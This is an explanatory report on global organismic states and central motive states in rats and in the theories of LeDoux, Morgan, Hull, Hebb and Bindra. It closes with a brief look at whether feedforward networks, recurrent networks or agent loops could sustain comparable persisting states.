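# Global organismic states and central motive states: how one survival need reorganizes a whole system, and whether machines can do the same

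## What is a global organismic state?

A global organismic state is a condition in which a single survival need, such as escaping danger or finding food, temporarily takes over much of an animal's brain and body. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux named it in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), where he argued that scientists could study how animals survive without first settling what animals feel. The idea is older than the name, since several psychologists wrote from the 1940s onward of a "central motive state", a lasting condition inside the brain that readies an animal for one class of stimuli and actions. Biologists have since described comparable states in animals as different as rodents and flies. The idea also raises the question of whether machines can have such states, because some artificial networks carry traces of recent events and others do not.

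### A hungry rat smells a cat

Engelke, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a clear example in *A hypothalamic-thalamostriatal circuit that controls approach-avoidance conflict in rats*. They kept rats short of food and trained them to press a lever for sugar pellets whenever a signal of light and sound came on. On the test day, they placed filter paper near the food dish, with cat saliva on it for nine rats and a neutral odor for seven. The rats that smelled cat froze, kept their distance, and repeatedly put their heads out to check for danger. They spent less time around the food, pressed the lever less often, and took longer to start pressing after the signal came on, even though they were still hungry and the signal still meant that pellets were available.

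The changes go beyond movement. A review by Takahashi (2014), *Olfactory systems and neural circuits that modulate predator odor fear*, reports that a collar worn by a cat causes a sustained rise in a rat's blood pressure, though not in its heart rate. Cat odor also makes rats secrete more stress hormones. Ordinary activities also decline. In *Defensive Aggregation (Huddling) in Rattus Norvegicus toward Predator Odor*, rats near cat fur groomed themselves less, and rats tested in groups also played less and groomed one another less.

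The effects of a threat can persist after it is gone. When Engelke and colleagues returned their rats to the same chamber the next day, without cat odor, the rats still held back from seeking food. Muñoz-Abellán and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral and Endocrine Consequences of Simultaneous Exposure to Two Different Stressors*, waited eight days before putting rats in the old setting with a clean cloth for fifteen minutes. Rats that had smelled cat there were sluggish for the first ten minutes and avoided the cloth for all fifteen.

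Rats do not always respond this way. The field study *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food* found that wild rats did not avoid these scents when collecting food on familiar ground. The hungry rats in the laboratory smelled cat odor in a small chamber, and that setting probably contributed to their response.

### The parts of the episode

LeDoux's account starts from the survival circuit, a brain circuit that detects one kind of challenge or opportunity and organizes the response to it. He lists, at a minimum, circuits for defense, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He expects some of these to split further, and doubts, for example, that there is a single defense circuit. Two such circuits matter for the rat, one for defense and one for feeding.

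A trigger is a stimulus that activates a survival circuit. Cat odor is an innate trigger for rats because it works without any earlier bad experience of cats. The chamber is a learned trigger because it could make the rat wary by itself only after the rat had smelled cat there. Pavlovian conditioning is the process that turns a neutral stimulus into a learned trigger by pairing it with something that already matters biologically. In the usual laboratory version, researchers pair a tone with an electric shock to the feet until the tone alone makes the rat freeze. Chu, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *A fear conditioned cue orchestrates a suite of behaviors in rats*, found that one such cue sets off a range of behaviors, not only freezing. Many researchers call the procedure fear conditioning, but LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, prefers "threat conditioning"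 because that name does not assume a feeling.

Pressing the lever is an instrumental action, one that an animal has learned because of its results. Freezing doesn't have to be learned this way. The light and sound that signal pellets are an incentive, a stimulus that motivates learned action by attracting or repelling an animal. A stimulus can have several of these roles at once. The smell of a cat triggers the rat's defense circuit, but it also repels the rat from the dish and guides any learned actions that might get it to safety.

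In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) concludes that hunger works mainly by making food and its cues more attractive. He reviews the evidence against an older explanation, that hunger is mainly a drive, which arises from a bodily need and energizes behavior until the need subsides. Rats do not generally eat more in a place where they have repeatedly been hungry, but a cue they associate with eating while hungry can make them eat even when they are no longer hungry. On Berridge's view, the food signal attracts the rat partly because the rat is short of food, and the smell of cat has to compete with that attraction.

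Generalized arousal is a broad rise in the responsiveness of brain and body that is not tied to one need. It depends in part on neuromodulators, chemicals such as noradrenaline and dopamine that change how readily many neurons respond. LeDoux notes that neuromodulators adjust activity more than they start it, and that they most strongly affect neurons that are already active. This may help explain how a chemical released across much of the brain can still serve a particular need. If a rat is already processing the smell of a cat, the chemical would boost that processing most.

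LeDoux defines a global organismic state as the combined result of activity in a particular survival circuit, activity in the systems that motivate learned action, and generalized arousal. In this state, the brain's resources are "coordinated and monopolized" for meeting a challenge or using an opportunity. Whether the animal feels anything during such a state is a separate question.

### States and reflexes

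The knee-jerk reflex links one stimulus, a tap below the kneecap, to one response, a kick. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, Adolphs (2026) contrasts this with an internal state such as fear, which many stimuli can produce and which can lead to many responses (he uses emotion words for functional states and leaves conscious experience aside). A tiger, a bear, a person with a gun or the mere expectation of one can all produce fear, and the same state can lead to hiding, running or fighting back.

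The most useful part of the contrast here is that a state changes the response to stimuli that had nothing to do with setting it off. Engelke and colleagues observed this in single neurons. They recorded from the front of the paraventricular thalamus, a small region near the midline of the brain, while presenting the same food signal, a light and a sound, first without cat odor and then with it. Once the rat could smell cat, only 5 of the 25 neurons that the food signal had excited were still excited by it, and only 4 of the 22 it had inhibited were still inhibited. Other neurons in the same region began responding to the food signal only after the odor was introduced.

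Berridge describes an even sharper reversal. Rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. Experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which gave them an appetite for salt they had never had before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition and had learned nothing new about the lever. *Histamine and motivation* argues more generally that a fixed link between stimulus and response is an unsatisfactory model of animals with nervous systems, because the same animal in the same setting does different things at different times.

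While the odor is in the air and the hormones are in the blood, it is hard to rule out that both cases are elaborate reflexes. The rat might simply have one response to "food signal" and another to "food signal plus cat odor", and the sodium-depleted rat might have a response to "lever plus certain hormones". This explanation is harder to defend when the responses stay altered after the odor is gone, because the odor can then no longer be part of the stimulus.

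The boundary between states and reflexes is also blurry in nature. Adolphs gives the example of birds' courtship displays, which have complex sequences and persist for a while like states, but tend to be all-or-none and to need a specific stimulus like reflexes. He suspects that the exact boundary is partly a matter of convention.

### Five marks

We still need a test, especially for systems that have no hypothalamus to inspect. This report uses five marks as a working test: specificity to one need, breadth of effect, priority over other needs, persistence after the trigger, and an ending when the need is met. The marks are drawn from several writers, and neither LeDoux nor anyone else has proposed the combination as a definition. Four of them come fairly directly from LeDoux's 2012 text.

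A global organismic state is more specific than general excitement. LeDoux argues that states can be global and still differ from one another, and he cites behavioral evidence. A hungry rat pressing a lever for food presses more when it encounters a cue for food, and the increase is smaller when the cue signals water. A cue for shock makes it press less. If cues simply energized behavior, all three should have made the rat press more.

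A global organismic state is called "global" because it changes many of an animal's functions at once, so a rat that only froze would not be in one. In LeDoux's description, the animal becomes more sensitive to relevant stimuli, retrieves relevant memories, forms new ones, and becomes more likely to perform learned actions that serve the need. Its body also changes.

Priority means that the dominant need suppresses other needs. LeDoux writes that threats shut down eating, drinking and sex, though an animal close to starvation will eventually take risks for food. Engelke and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing rats that had gone 24 hours without food with rats that had gone 72. The hungrier rats froze less and spent less time checking for danger, but the smell of cat suppressed their food seeking just as much. Hunger had weakened one part of the defensive response but not another,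 so priority can differ between components. Priority alone does not distinguish a state from a reflex. A blink also interrupts whatever else the eyelid was doing, and Adolphs counts priority among the features that states inherited from reflexes.

In LeDoux's account, an episode driven by appetite is essentially over when the animal has eaten, drunk or mated. An episode driven by danger ends when the animal reaches safety, which is harder for an experimenter to identify because no distinct event, such as swallowing, marks it. To pass the test, the state must stop because the need has been met, not merely because the stimulus went away.

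Persistence, the remaining feature, has the least support in LeDoux's 2012 text. He says that circulating hormones act slowly and so can prolong the state. He also describes a loop in which arousal makes the survival circuit more responsive, but outside stimuli have to keep driving that loop. Older theorists were more explicit. *The dark side of emotion* quotes the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who described motivation as a label for "relatively persisting states" that make an animal start and continue actions toward a goal. Adolphs also lists persistence as a feature of the states he studies.

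The best illustration in rats comes from colonies living in burrows. *The characterization and modelling of antipredator defensive behavior* (Blanchard and colleagues, 1990) describes what these rats do after meeting a cat on the surface. They flee into the burrows and stay still. At first they spend about half their time making ultrasonic cries, which fade over one to two hours. Later they investigate the place where the cat was, and when they start eating on the surface again, they eat in shorter bouts.

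The fading cries are better evidence of a persisting state than the wariness rats still showed one or eight days later, because the cries decline continuously from the encounter itself. The later wariness is ambiguous. A rat may have spent the interval in its home cage in no special state, then entered a new one when it met the chamber again, which by then was a learned trigger. Takahashi reports that rats avoided the place less the next day if experimenters had temporarily switched off part of the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, straight after the exposure. This suggests that the later wariness depended on a stored memory, which could have restarted the state after it had ended. An observer who saw only the second visit could not distinguish this from a state that had never stopped.

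### Why persistence makes machines a hard case

In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output, and nothing carries over to the next input. In a recurrent network, activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next. In an agent loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs through the world, a memory store or text the system has written.

The difference between the first two takes only a line of notation each. Write x for the input at a given step, y for the output and h for the network's internal activity. With its connections fixed, a feedforward network computes

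y(t) = f(x(t))

and a recurrent network computes

h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)), with y(t) = f(h(t)).

Suppose the input contains a cat at step 1 and only food at step 2. The feedforward network's output at step 2 depends on the food alone. In the recurrent network, the cat can leave a trace in h(1), which helps determine h(2), and so can change how the network responds to the food. Adolphs similarly points out that feedback loops in nervous systems can hold long-lasting states that simple feedforward circuits cannot.

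A feedforward network could in principle show some of the other, less demanding marks while the cat is in its input. The cat could alter many parts of the computation in a way specific to danger and override any response to food, much as the cat's odor does in a rat. But these effects would disappear at the next step once the cat was removed from the input, whether or not the danger had passed, so the network fails on both persistence and how the state ends.

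An agent loop complicates this because the network's outputs affect its later inputs. If the same feedforward network controls a robot that retreats to a corner when it sees a cat, its next input is a view from the corner. The network might also write "cat nearby" in a file that forms part of every later input. The robot may then stay wary for hours with no cat in sight, although nothing inside the network lasts from one step to the next. One could say that the whole loop, including the file, is in a persisting state, or equally that the note triggers the network afresh at each step, much as the chamber may have done to the rat on its second day.

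## What did Morgan, Hebb and Bindra mean by a central motive state?

The idea of a central motive state came out of a puzzle about hunger. In the early twentieth century, many physiologists thought of hunger as a sensation from the stomach. Anton Carlson, for example, described it in 1916 as the mild pain of a contracting stomach. On this view, a hungry animal looks for food to relieve discomfort, much as a person shifts in an uncomfortable chair.

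But animals ate no less after surgeons removed the stomach or cut its nerves, which kept the sensation from reaching the brain. Blood sugar was another obvious explanation for hunger, but people in a 1938 experiment reported hunger even though their blood sugar had not changed. Sexual behavior posed a similar problem because it can persist after the genitals lose sensation.

Explaining why animals stop drinking was just as hard. A thirsty dog drinks roughly as much water as it lacks, and it stops before its body has absorbed the water. In 1939 Bellows reported that dogs stopped drinking even when the water ran out through a surgical opening in the throat, so that they absorbed little or none of it.

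The psychologist Karl Lashley had already argued in 1930 that the spinal reflex is a poor model for most behavior. In the scratch reflex, an experimenter can match the irritated patch of skin to the responding muscles almost point for point. Lashley thought that experiments and clinical cases had failed to show any such match in more complex behavior. In 1942, Frank Beach, who studied mating, proposed a "central excitatory mechanism" that would influence behavior without being part of the incoming sensory signals. Beach and Donald Hebb had both been Lashley's students in Chicago, according to Richard Brown's *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (2020).

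### Morgan's answer

Clifford Morgan, another American psychologist, discussed the central motive state in his textbook *Physiological Psychology* (1943). According to Judson Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Morgan meant the combined neural activity that underlies motivated behavior. Signals from the senses can start this activity, and so can hormones and other chemicals in the blood, which act on the brain directly or through receptors inside the body. An empty stomach may therefore contribute to hunger without being necessary for it.

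Once a central motive state has started, it lasts, and it does not depend on input from any one sense. It makes the animal generally active, so a hungry rat may become restless even in an empty cage. It also makes the rat respond more readily to some stimuli than to others, and the rat may perform particular acts without a particular stimulus.

A rat can be restless for many reasons, so an observer cannot tell from general activity alone which state the rat is in, or whether it is in one at all. If the rat ignores water and searches for food, that selectivity is much better evidence that it is hungry. Hebb later qualified Morgan's claim about general activity. He thought an animal should be restless only when its surroundings fail to supply what it is ready for, so a hungry rat with food in front of it should not pace.

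Morgan also listed four ways the state could end. Whatever started it might go away, as when a hormone leaves the blood. The body might release a different chemical that suppresses the state directly. Sensory stimulation might end it, or the animal might end it by performing the acts that the state had prompted.

Either of the last two could explain why the dogs stopped drinking while they still lacked water, since they had tasted and swallowed it. This complicates the last of the five marks, that a state should end when the animal has met its need. The brain cannot observe the need directly, so it relies on signs such as taste and swallowing, which can indicate that the animal has drunk enough even when, because of surgery, it has not.

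Judson Brown complained that Morgan never set out his theory formally or applied it to experiments that manipulated motivation. The complaint seems fair. Morgan listed what a central state would have to do, but he did not say which neurons sustain the state or how long a given state should last.

Eliot Stellar, Morgan's coauthor on a later version of the textbook, located the state in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate eating, drinking, body temperature and hormones. In *The physiology of motivation*, Stellar (1954) proposed that the amount of motivated behavior depends on the amount of activity in certain excitatory centers of the hypothalamus.

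Giving a central motive state a location in the brain makes the idea easier to test, because an experimenter can damage or stimulate that center and see whether the behavior changes. *The elusive concept of sexual motivation* describes the same strategy for sex. If removing an animal's sex glands, altering a chemical transmitter or damaging part of the brain changes its sexual motivation, then the abstract concept is connected to something physical. Such a result would not show whether one lasting state lies between the cause and the behavior, because the glands might instead affect several separate mechanisms that each contribute a little to mating.

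### One drive for every need

The leading alternative was the theory of Clark Hull, who in 1943 treated motivation as a single quantity, which he called drive. Different needs, such as hunger and thirst, all contribute to it. Drive then multiplies whatever habits the animal has. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* gives Hull's rule in a form that simplifies to

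E = H × D

where H is the strength of a habit, D is the level of drive, and E is the resulting tendency to perform the response.

In Judson Brown's example, a rat has pressed the left lever for food more often than the right, so its habit strengths are 10 for the left and 5 for the right. If 23 hours without food give a drive of 4, its tendencies to press them are 40 and 20, a difference of 20. If the rat then eats and its drive falls to 2, the tendencies fall to 20 and 10, and the difference shrinks to 10. The rat should therefore choose the left lever more reliably when it is hungrier.

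Drive in this example affects which lever the rat chooses only by widening an existing gap. If the left lever were the wrong one, more hunger would make the rat perform worse. Morgan's state differs mainly because it favors food over water, or a mate over food. Hull kept drive itself general but had another way to explain behavior specific to a need. He supposed that each need also produces its own internal stimuli, and that an animal can learn to respond to these as it does to a light or a sound.

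Those internal stimuli might explain the behavior without any motivational state, if hunger is just one more cue. A rat that learned to run while hungry would then run more slowly after a meal because the feeling of hunger, part of the familiar situation, was gone. Section 1 raised a similar possibility about the smell of cat.

Judson Brown considered several experiments with this in mind. Deese and Carpenter (1951) gave one group of rats 24 trials of running down an alley for food after 22 hours without eating. The rats then ran somewhat more slowly when they were fed beforehand. This could be due to lower drive or the loss of a familiar cue, since a meal causes both.

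Loess (1952) made the opposite change. His rats learned to press levers after 3 hours without food, and they responded faster when he tested them after 32 hours. If hunger were only a cue, the unfamiliar cue of severe hunger should have made them respond less readily. The result favors the view that hunger does more than add a stimulus, but it is not decisive. Brown points out that a defender of the cue theory can assume, for example, that familiar hunger cues become more intense, or that the new cues already help the response because of earlier learning.

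### Hebb in 1949: motivation without a separate drive

LeDoux lists Hebb among those who proposed the central motive state. Hebb used the phrase in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) but credited it to Morgan. *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó on Donald O. Hebb's neuropsychological theory* reports that Hebb considered Morgan's textbook the most directly relevant of his reference works, especially for his chapter on pain and hunger.

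According to Hebb, psychologists kept finding that an animal's response depends on more than the stimulus in front of it, but ignored this when they built theories in which the stimulus controlled everything. They had invented many words for the other influences, such as "attention", "set", "expectancy" and "need", and Hebb included Morgan's central motive state among them. He argued that all these terms referred to brain activity that affects behavior selectively and is not part of current sensory input.

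The physiology of the time gave him some reason to believe in such activity. Recordings from the scalp and from single cells indicated that the brain is always active, so signals from the senses add to activity already under way. Anatomists, especially Rafael Lorente de Nó, had also found that neurons form closed loops, in which a signal can return to where it began. Earlier researchers had pictured the nervous system more as a set of one-way routes from sense organ to muscle.

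Hull defined a need as the lack of something that the individual or the species requires for survival, and he thought needs work by stimulating receptors. Hebb objected that the absence of a mate cannot stimulate a receptor. Also, a castrated male injected with male hormone behaves sexually like a normal animal, although the injection does not enable him to reproduce.

Hull also held that learning depends on the reduction of a need. But rats that wander through a maze without reward still learn about it, since they make few errors when they are later hungry and run it for food. Hunger, thirst, pain and sex also don't seem to be the only things that move an animal to act. Hebb gave the example of children who avoid dark places, although nothing bad has ever happened to them there, and who learn how to get a parent to turn on the light.

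Hebb explained motivation by organized brain activity rather than by need. A cell assembly, in his theory, is a group of neurons that briefly work as a unit because they have often been active together. A phase sequence is a series of assemblies, each helping to set off the next, and he thought a train of thought was one such sequence. He used "motivation" to mean the existence of an organized phase sequence, its direction, and how long it keeps that direction, not something added to the sequence. A waking adult animal is therefore always motivated to some degree, though the direction may change often.

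Hebb identified Morgan's central motive state with a phase sequence of this kind. Hunger for one kind of food might be the series A, B, C, and hunger for another the series A, B, D. The different hungers could then share most of their machinery and still lead to different behavior. Rats that lack any one of a dozen or so substances will choose a diet that contains it, and this idea appealed to Hebb because it spared him from supposing a separate mechanism for each.

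If hunger is organized brain activity, it can rise and fall independently of the body's need for food. Hebb's example was salted nuts, which are easy to leave alone until one has eaten a mouthful. The mouthful cannot have increased the need for food, and chewing and swallowing quiet the stomach, yet the person is hungrier than before. Conversely, starving people almost stop feeling hungry around the fourth day, when they need food far more than on the first. Hebb suggested that hunger had become organized when the brain was only slightly short of nutrients, and that a severe shortage disrupted the timing this organization depends on.

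Hebb also thought that animals have to learn to be hungry in the adult sense, and tried to show this with two small experiments. In the first, six rats spent eight days getting used to an enclosed field that contained movable objects. Hebb then took away their food for 24 hours, put them back in the field with food, and measured how long they ate over the next two minutes. They ate for 79 seconds on average, and one ate for only 35. They ate longer on later days, but for less time again whenever Hebb interrupted the practice or rearranged the objects.

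The second experiment took place in a living cage, where there was little to explore. Ten rats that had gone 24 hours without food ate for an average of 41 seconds out of 300. On the next test, which followed 48 hours without food, they ate for 140 seconds. Hebb concluded that a rat must learn to eat as much as it needs, but the rats may have eaten more on the later test because they needed more. The first experiment is better evidence, since the rats' need was about the same each time while their eating rose and fell with practice. But in that experiment, a rearranged field gave the rats something to investigate, which may have kept them from the food without making them less hungry.

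### Hebb in 1955: an engine without a steering gear

A few years later Hebb changed his mind. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) first restated his old position in its strongest form, which was that the brain is alive, living things are active, and so a brain with enough food and oxygen will stay active. On this view, behavior needed no separate drive to energize it, and only its direction remained to be explained.

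Some of Hebb's evidence had come from a city school, where about 600 pupils aged 6 to 15 learned one day that they no longer had to do any work. A child who disturbed the others had to go outside and play, and a child who behaved well could do more work. Within a day or two, all of them found that, up to a point, they preferred working to doing nothing. Hebb had taken this as a sign that people are active by nature and don't need hunger or pain to make them act.

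An experiment by his colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott troubled Hebb. They paid college students $20 a day, plus room and board, to do nothing. The students spent 24 hours a day seeing nothing and hearing and touching very little. They got food whenever they asked, suffered no pain, and earned far more than they could elsewhere. If a well-fed brain keeps itself going, the students should have found this an easy way to make a living.

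The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, and then became more and more unhappy. They wanted stimulation of almost any kind. Some could ask for a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a grown man might ask for it 15 or 20 times in 30 hours. Others asked repeatedly for an old stock-market report. One student, who really needed money, gave up his $20 a day for hard labor that paid $7 or $8.

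A defender of drives could say that the students had a drive to explore, and Hebb agreed that this would explain most of what they did. Boredom alone would therefore not have refuted his theory. He was more worried about their thinking. After four or five hours the students reported that they could not follow a connected train of thought. Their scores on problem-solving and intelligence tests fell, although the experimenters saw no serious emotional change. The students' motivation to study remained poor for a day or more after they came out. If phase sequences organize and sustain themselves, they should have continued in the quiet and recovered promptly afterward.

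Hebb does not give the number of students or their test scores, so it is hard to judge from his account how badly their thinking suffered. The reports of drifting thought also come from the students themselves. Still, the result is a problem for a theory in which thought needs no outside support, and Hebb treated it as one.

Hebb found a possible explanation in the brainstem. Signals from the senses reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by two routes. The first is fast and direct and carries the details of what is out there. The second runs through a tangle of fibers in the brainstem, where signals from different senses mix before spreading widely over the cortex. These mixed signals keep the cortex able to use the messages from the direct route, though they no longer carry distinct messages themselves. Moruzzi and Magoun had described this arousal system in 1949. Extensive damage to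 its waking center leaves an animal permanently comatose.

A sensory event thus both guides behavior, which Hebb called its cue function, and arouses the brain. The isolated students had lost most of both effects. Hebb proposed that arousal is the same thing as a general drive. Arousal fits the old description of drive as "an engine but not a steering gear". It also fits the claim that learning depends on drive, because an animal that is not awake and alert learns little. The cortex also sends signals down to the arousal system, which is how a thought alone can be exciting.

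Hebb then described how arousal affects performance, using a curve that plots the effectiveness of cues against the level of arousal. The curve rises to a peak and then falls. At low levels, more arousal supports whatever the cortex is doing, so an animal tends to repeat actions that bring stimulation. At high levels, arousal may also strengthen irrelevant responses, which interfere with the useful ones. The same kind of stimulus can therefore attract an animal when mild and repel it when strong. Hebb thought this explained why people enjoy thrillers, difficult card games and moderate danger.

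He offered the curve as a hypothesis, not a plot of measurements. He based its falling side mostly on reports of people in danger. Tyhurst had found that only 12 to 25 percent of people in various disasters responded intelligently, while a similar share were confused, could not get out of bed, or cried and screamed. Marshall had written that no more than 15 to 25 percent of soldiers under attack fired their rifles, a figure historians have since disputed. These reports make it plausible that extreme danger often impairs behavior, but they don't measure arousal, so they can't establish the shape of the curve.

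If drive is general arousal, hunger, pain and sex are no longer separate drives. Hebb suggested that there might be just one drive state, which different conditions can arouse. Stellar had argued for separate mechanisms in the hypothalamus, and Hebb accepted that some regions there control eating, but he doubted that those regions motivate anything. Miller, Bailey and Stevenson had found in 1950 that rats with certain hypothalamic damage ate more while seeming less hungry by other measures. Hebb thought that a mechanism that motivates eating should energize other mechanisms, and this finding suggested that these regions did not.

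Hebb's general drive is not a central motive state by the five marks, because it is not specific to one need. In his 1949 account, hunger and fear would have differed in the content of their phase sequences, but in his 1955 account they share one general drive and differ only in their cues. This drive is much closer to generalized arousal, which is only one ingredient of LeDoux's global organismic state. Hebb warned that the arousal system might have several parts with different functions, and later critics of unitary arousal took that point much further.

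### From drives to incentives

Drive theory also had difficulty explaining some rewards. Hull held that a reward works by reducing a need, so food should reward a rat because it nourishes the rat. But Hebb could cite work by Sheffield and Roby from 1950 in which saccharin, which is sweet but provides no nourishment, rewarded rats. In 1951, Sheffield and other colleagues reported that copulation was rewarding even when the animals did not complete it.

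A follower of Hull could reply that rats may have learned to like saccharin because sweet tastes had usually come with nourishment. Hebb did not think such learned rewards could explain either finding, but he said so only in passing and gave no argument. The results showed at least that a stimulus can be rewarding even when it reduces no need at the time.

Kenneth Spence, who otherwise followed Hull closely, made room for this by adding a second motivational quantity, K, for incentive. On Judson Brown's description of how the parts combine, the rule becomes

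E = H × (D + K)

K grows with the size and tastiness of the reward and with the number of times the animal has had it. In an invented example, a rat with a habit strength of 10 and a drive of 2 has a tendency of 30 if the incentive is worth 1, and a tendency of 50 if it is worth 3. The tendency is stronger in the second case because the rat expects a better reward, though it is equally hungry in both. Spence thought this expectation consists of small anticipatory responses, such as the chewing and salivating of a rat that has often eaten in the same place.

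Spence had moved part of motivation from the body's needs to the things an animal wants, but his incentive still worked like Hull's drive, by multiplying the tendency to make a response. Dalbir Bindra, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, changed that too. Hebb had thanked him for discussions that shaped the 1955 paper. Between 1968 and 1978, Bindra developed a theory in which the central motive state is neither a general energizer nor simply an effect of need.

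In 1969 Bindra observed that psychologists usually treated emotions as responses to outside events and motivation as something that arises within. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes his alternative, in which the body's condition and an incentive stimulus act together to produce a central motive state, both in what people call emotion and in what they call motivation. A rat that has just eaten may ignore a pellet, and a starving rat with no food or sign of food has nothing in particular to approach. Hunger and the pellet together produce a state that neither would produce alone.

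One scheme can then cover both hunger and fear. The two differ in the kind of stimulus involved and in whether it attracts or repels the animal. They may also differ in how much they depend on the body's condition, since hunger seems to need a bodily shortage more than fear does. But results from the hungrier rats in Engelke and colleagues' experiment suggest that an animal's condition can affect fear too.

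In *How adaptive behavior is produced*, Bindra (1978) rejected the idea that rewards strengthen responses. He thought that animals learn which stimuli go together, and that the central motive state affects how strongly they perceive those stimuli rather than setting off a ready-made movement.

When a rat learns that a lever goes with food, the lever itself becomes attractive. If the rat is hungry when it sees the lever, its motivation strengthens the brain's representation of the lever, which Bindra called a "pexgo". A stronger representation is more likely to activate the machinery for a suitable act, such as walking toward the lever. Bindra called this machinery an "act-assembly". The rat's new position then changes what it sees, and the new perception activates the next act, until the rat reaches the lever and presses it.

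This indirect route makes behavior flexible. On Bindra's account, a rat assembles its response anew each time from what it currently perceives, so a rat that learned to approach a lever from the left can also reach it from the right. It could not do this if its response were a fixed sequence of movements. Psychologists call the ability to reach the same result by different movements motor equivalence, and Bindra considered it one of the main facts that reinforcement theories could not explain.

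The sodium-depleted rats that Berridge describes fit this account well. They had learned only that the lever was paired with salt. No reward had ever strengthened their approach to the lever, so there was no reinforced approach response for a drive to energize.

Bindra's theory also predicts that a state should affect many acts at once, because a single strengthened perception can influence any act for which it is relevant. This is a more definite account of breadth than Morgan gave. Bindra also described motivational states as "relatively persisting", which his theory explains less easily. A state that requires both a bodily condition and an incentive stimulus might be expected to end when the stimulus disappears. Learned cues, such as the place where a rat once smelled a cat, could explain some of this persistence. In an unfamiliar place without such cues, something inside the animal would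 have to keep the state going.

Morgan, Hebb, Bindra and Stellar agreed that something in the brain helps control behavior in addition to the current stimulus, but they disagreed about nearly everything else.

| Author | Where the state comes from | How specific it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan, 1943 | Signals from the senses and chemicals in the blood | Favors certain stimuli and acts, but also raises general activity | A long time, without input from any one sense |
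| Hebb, 1949 | Organized brain activity, which bodily needs can redirect | Each hunger has its own sequence of activity | As long as the activity keeps its direction |
| Stellar, 1954 | Excitatory centers in the hypothalamus | Hunger, pain and sex have separate mechanisms | As long as the centers stay active |
| Hebb, 1955 | The brainstem arousal system, with input from the senses and cortex | One general drive; cues supply the direction | As long as stimulation or thought maintains arousal |
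| Bindra, 1969–1978 | Bodily condition and incentive stimuli together | Concerns one class of stimuli and the acts suited to them | "Relatively persisting" |

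## How does one active survival circuit change the rest of the brain and body?

Morgan did not say which neurons sustain a central motive state. By 2012 neuroscientists had traced much of the circuitry that a rat uses to detect and respond to danger, so LeDoux could start from particular groups of neurons and follow their effects outward. He used defense as his main example because its circuits were the best understood. Other survival circuits may work somewhat differently.

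### From the trigger to the first responses

A defense circuit has to respond to predators and other sources of harm, but not to food or mates. A few chemicals in a cat's odor are enough to trigger a rat's defense circuit, even if the rat doesn't recognize a whole cat. Signals about these chemicals travel from the nose to the medial amygdala, then through two parts of the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region whose outputs drive defensive movements.

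Signals about a learned trigger take another route. After a tone has been paired with shocks, signals about the tone pass from the lateral amygdala to the central amygdala and then to the lower part of the periaqueductal gray, which makes the rat freeze. *Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014) describes how the tone comes to trigger this response. Before training, the tone only weakly excites neurons in the lateral amygdala. During training, the shock strongly excites the same neurons at the same time as the tone, which strengthens the connections that carry signals about the tone, so that the tone can later activate the circuit without the shock.

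This pathway explains only part of defense, because rats freeze mainly in confined spaces where they can't escape. In 2012, researchers had done little work on other responses to learned triggers and didn't know exactly how the innate and learned circuits are related. The periaqueductal gray also does more than relay signals. Damage to its lower part disrupts freezing, while damage to a higher part increases it, so the two parts seem to interact.

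The central amygdala also affects the body. Some of its outputs activate the sympathetic nerves, which make the adrenal glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline into the blood. Others act through the hypothalamus and pituitary gland to make the adrenal glands release cortisol. Signals from the body then return to the brain and add to its arousal.

Danger can slow an animal's heart while making the animal highly alert. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* describes a stage just after an animal detects a threat, when it freezes, its attention narrows to the threat, and its heart slows. Someone measuring only its heart rate might think it was calm.

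### The loop through the neuromodulators

The central amygdala also connects to neurons that release noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine. These chemicals reach much of the brain, so activity in one circuit can affect many others. In sensory areas they increase neurons' responses, which should help the animal attend to stimuli around it. In memory areas they help it retrieve memories and store new ones.

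A threat activates the survival circuit, the circuit triggers the release of neuromodulators, and these same chemicals make the circuit respond more strongly to the threat. According to *Fear Circuits in Panic Disorder*, noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, amplifies fear responses by interacting with the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. In *A brainstem-central amygdala circuit underlies defensive responses to learned threats*, Gu, Piper and colleagues (2019) provide evidence for the return connection this loop requires, from the brainstem to the central amygdala.

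LeDoux's account has no equations, but a simple sketch shows what a loop like this can do. Let x be the strength of the trigger, s the activity of the survival circuit, and m the level of a neuromodulator. Since neuromodulators mainly adjust activity that is already under way, m multiplies the effect of the trigger:

s = x(1 + gm), with m = ks

Here g is how strongly the chemical boosts the circuit, and k is how much of the chemical the circuit releases. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a steady level of

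s = x / (1 − gkx)

as long as gkx is less than 1. Suppose g is 0.5 and k is 1. A trigger of strength 1 then produces activity of 2, twice as much as it would without the loop. A trigger of strength 0.5 produces about 0.67. When the trigger disappears, x is 0 and so is s, however active the circuit was before.

The loop in this sketch strengthens a threat's effects but cannot keep the circuit active without the threat. This agrees with LeDoux's description, in which outside stimuli must keep driving the circuit.

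Hormones act more slowly than the brain's own neuromodulators, and LeDoux thinks this slowness lets them prolong the state. Cortisol passes from the blood into the brain and binds to receptors in several areas, while adrenaline affects the brain indirectly. In the sketch, a slow hormone would keep m high for a while after x fell to 0. The circuit would be quiet but would respond more strongly to the next trigger. If m were still 2, a weak trigger of strength 0.5 would immediately produce activity of 1 instead of 0.5.

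This would be a limited kind of persistence, since a rat in this condition would be easy to alarm but not necessarily defending itself. If its defensive activity continued without a trigger, something else would have to sustain it.

### What lever pressing shows about motivation
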